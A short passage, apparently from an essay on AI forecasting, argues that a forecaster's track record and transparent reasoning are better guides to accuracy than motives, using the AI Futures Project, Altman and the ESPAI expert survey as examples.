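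Motives also matter less when a forecaster shows their reasoning. A reader who suspects the AI Futures Project of wanting an early date can try other numbers in its model, but people who listen to Hassabis or Altman have to rely much more on the speaker's judgement and honesty.

A forecaster's record is a better guide to their accuracy than their motives are. Altman had obvious commercial reasons to predict that AI would produce new insights in 2026, and he was right. ESPAI's respondents had much less to gain from their forecast of when AI would solve open problems in mathematics, but it was off by more than twenty years.
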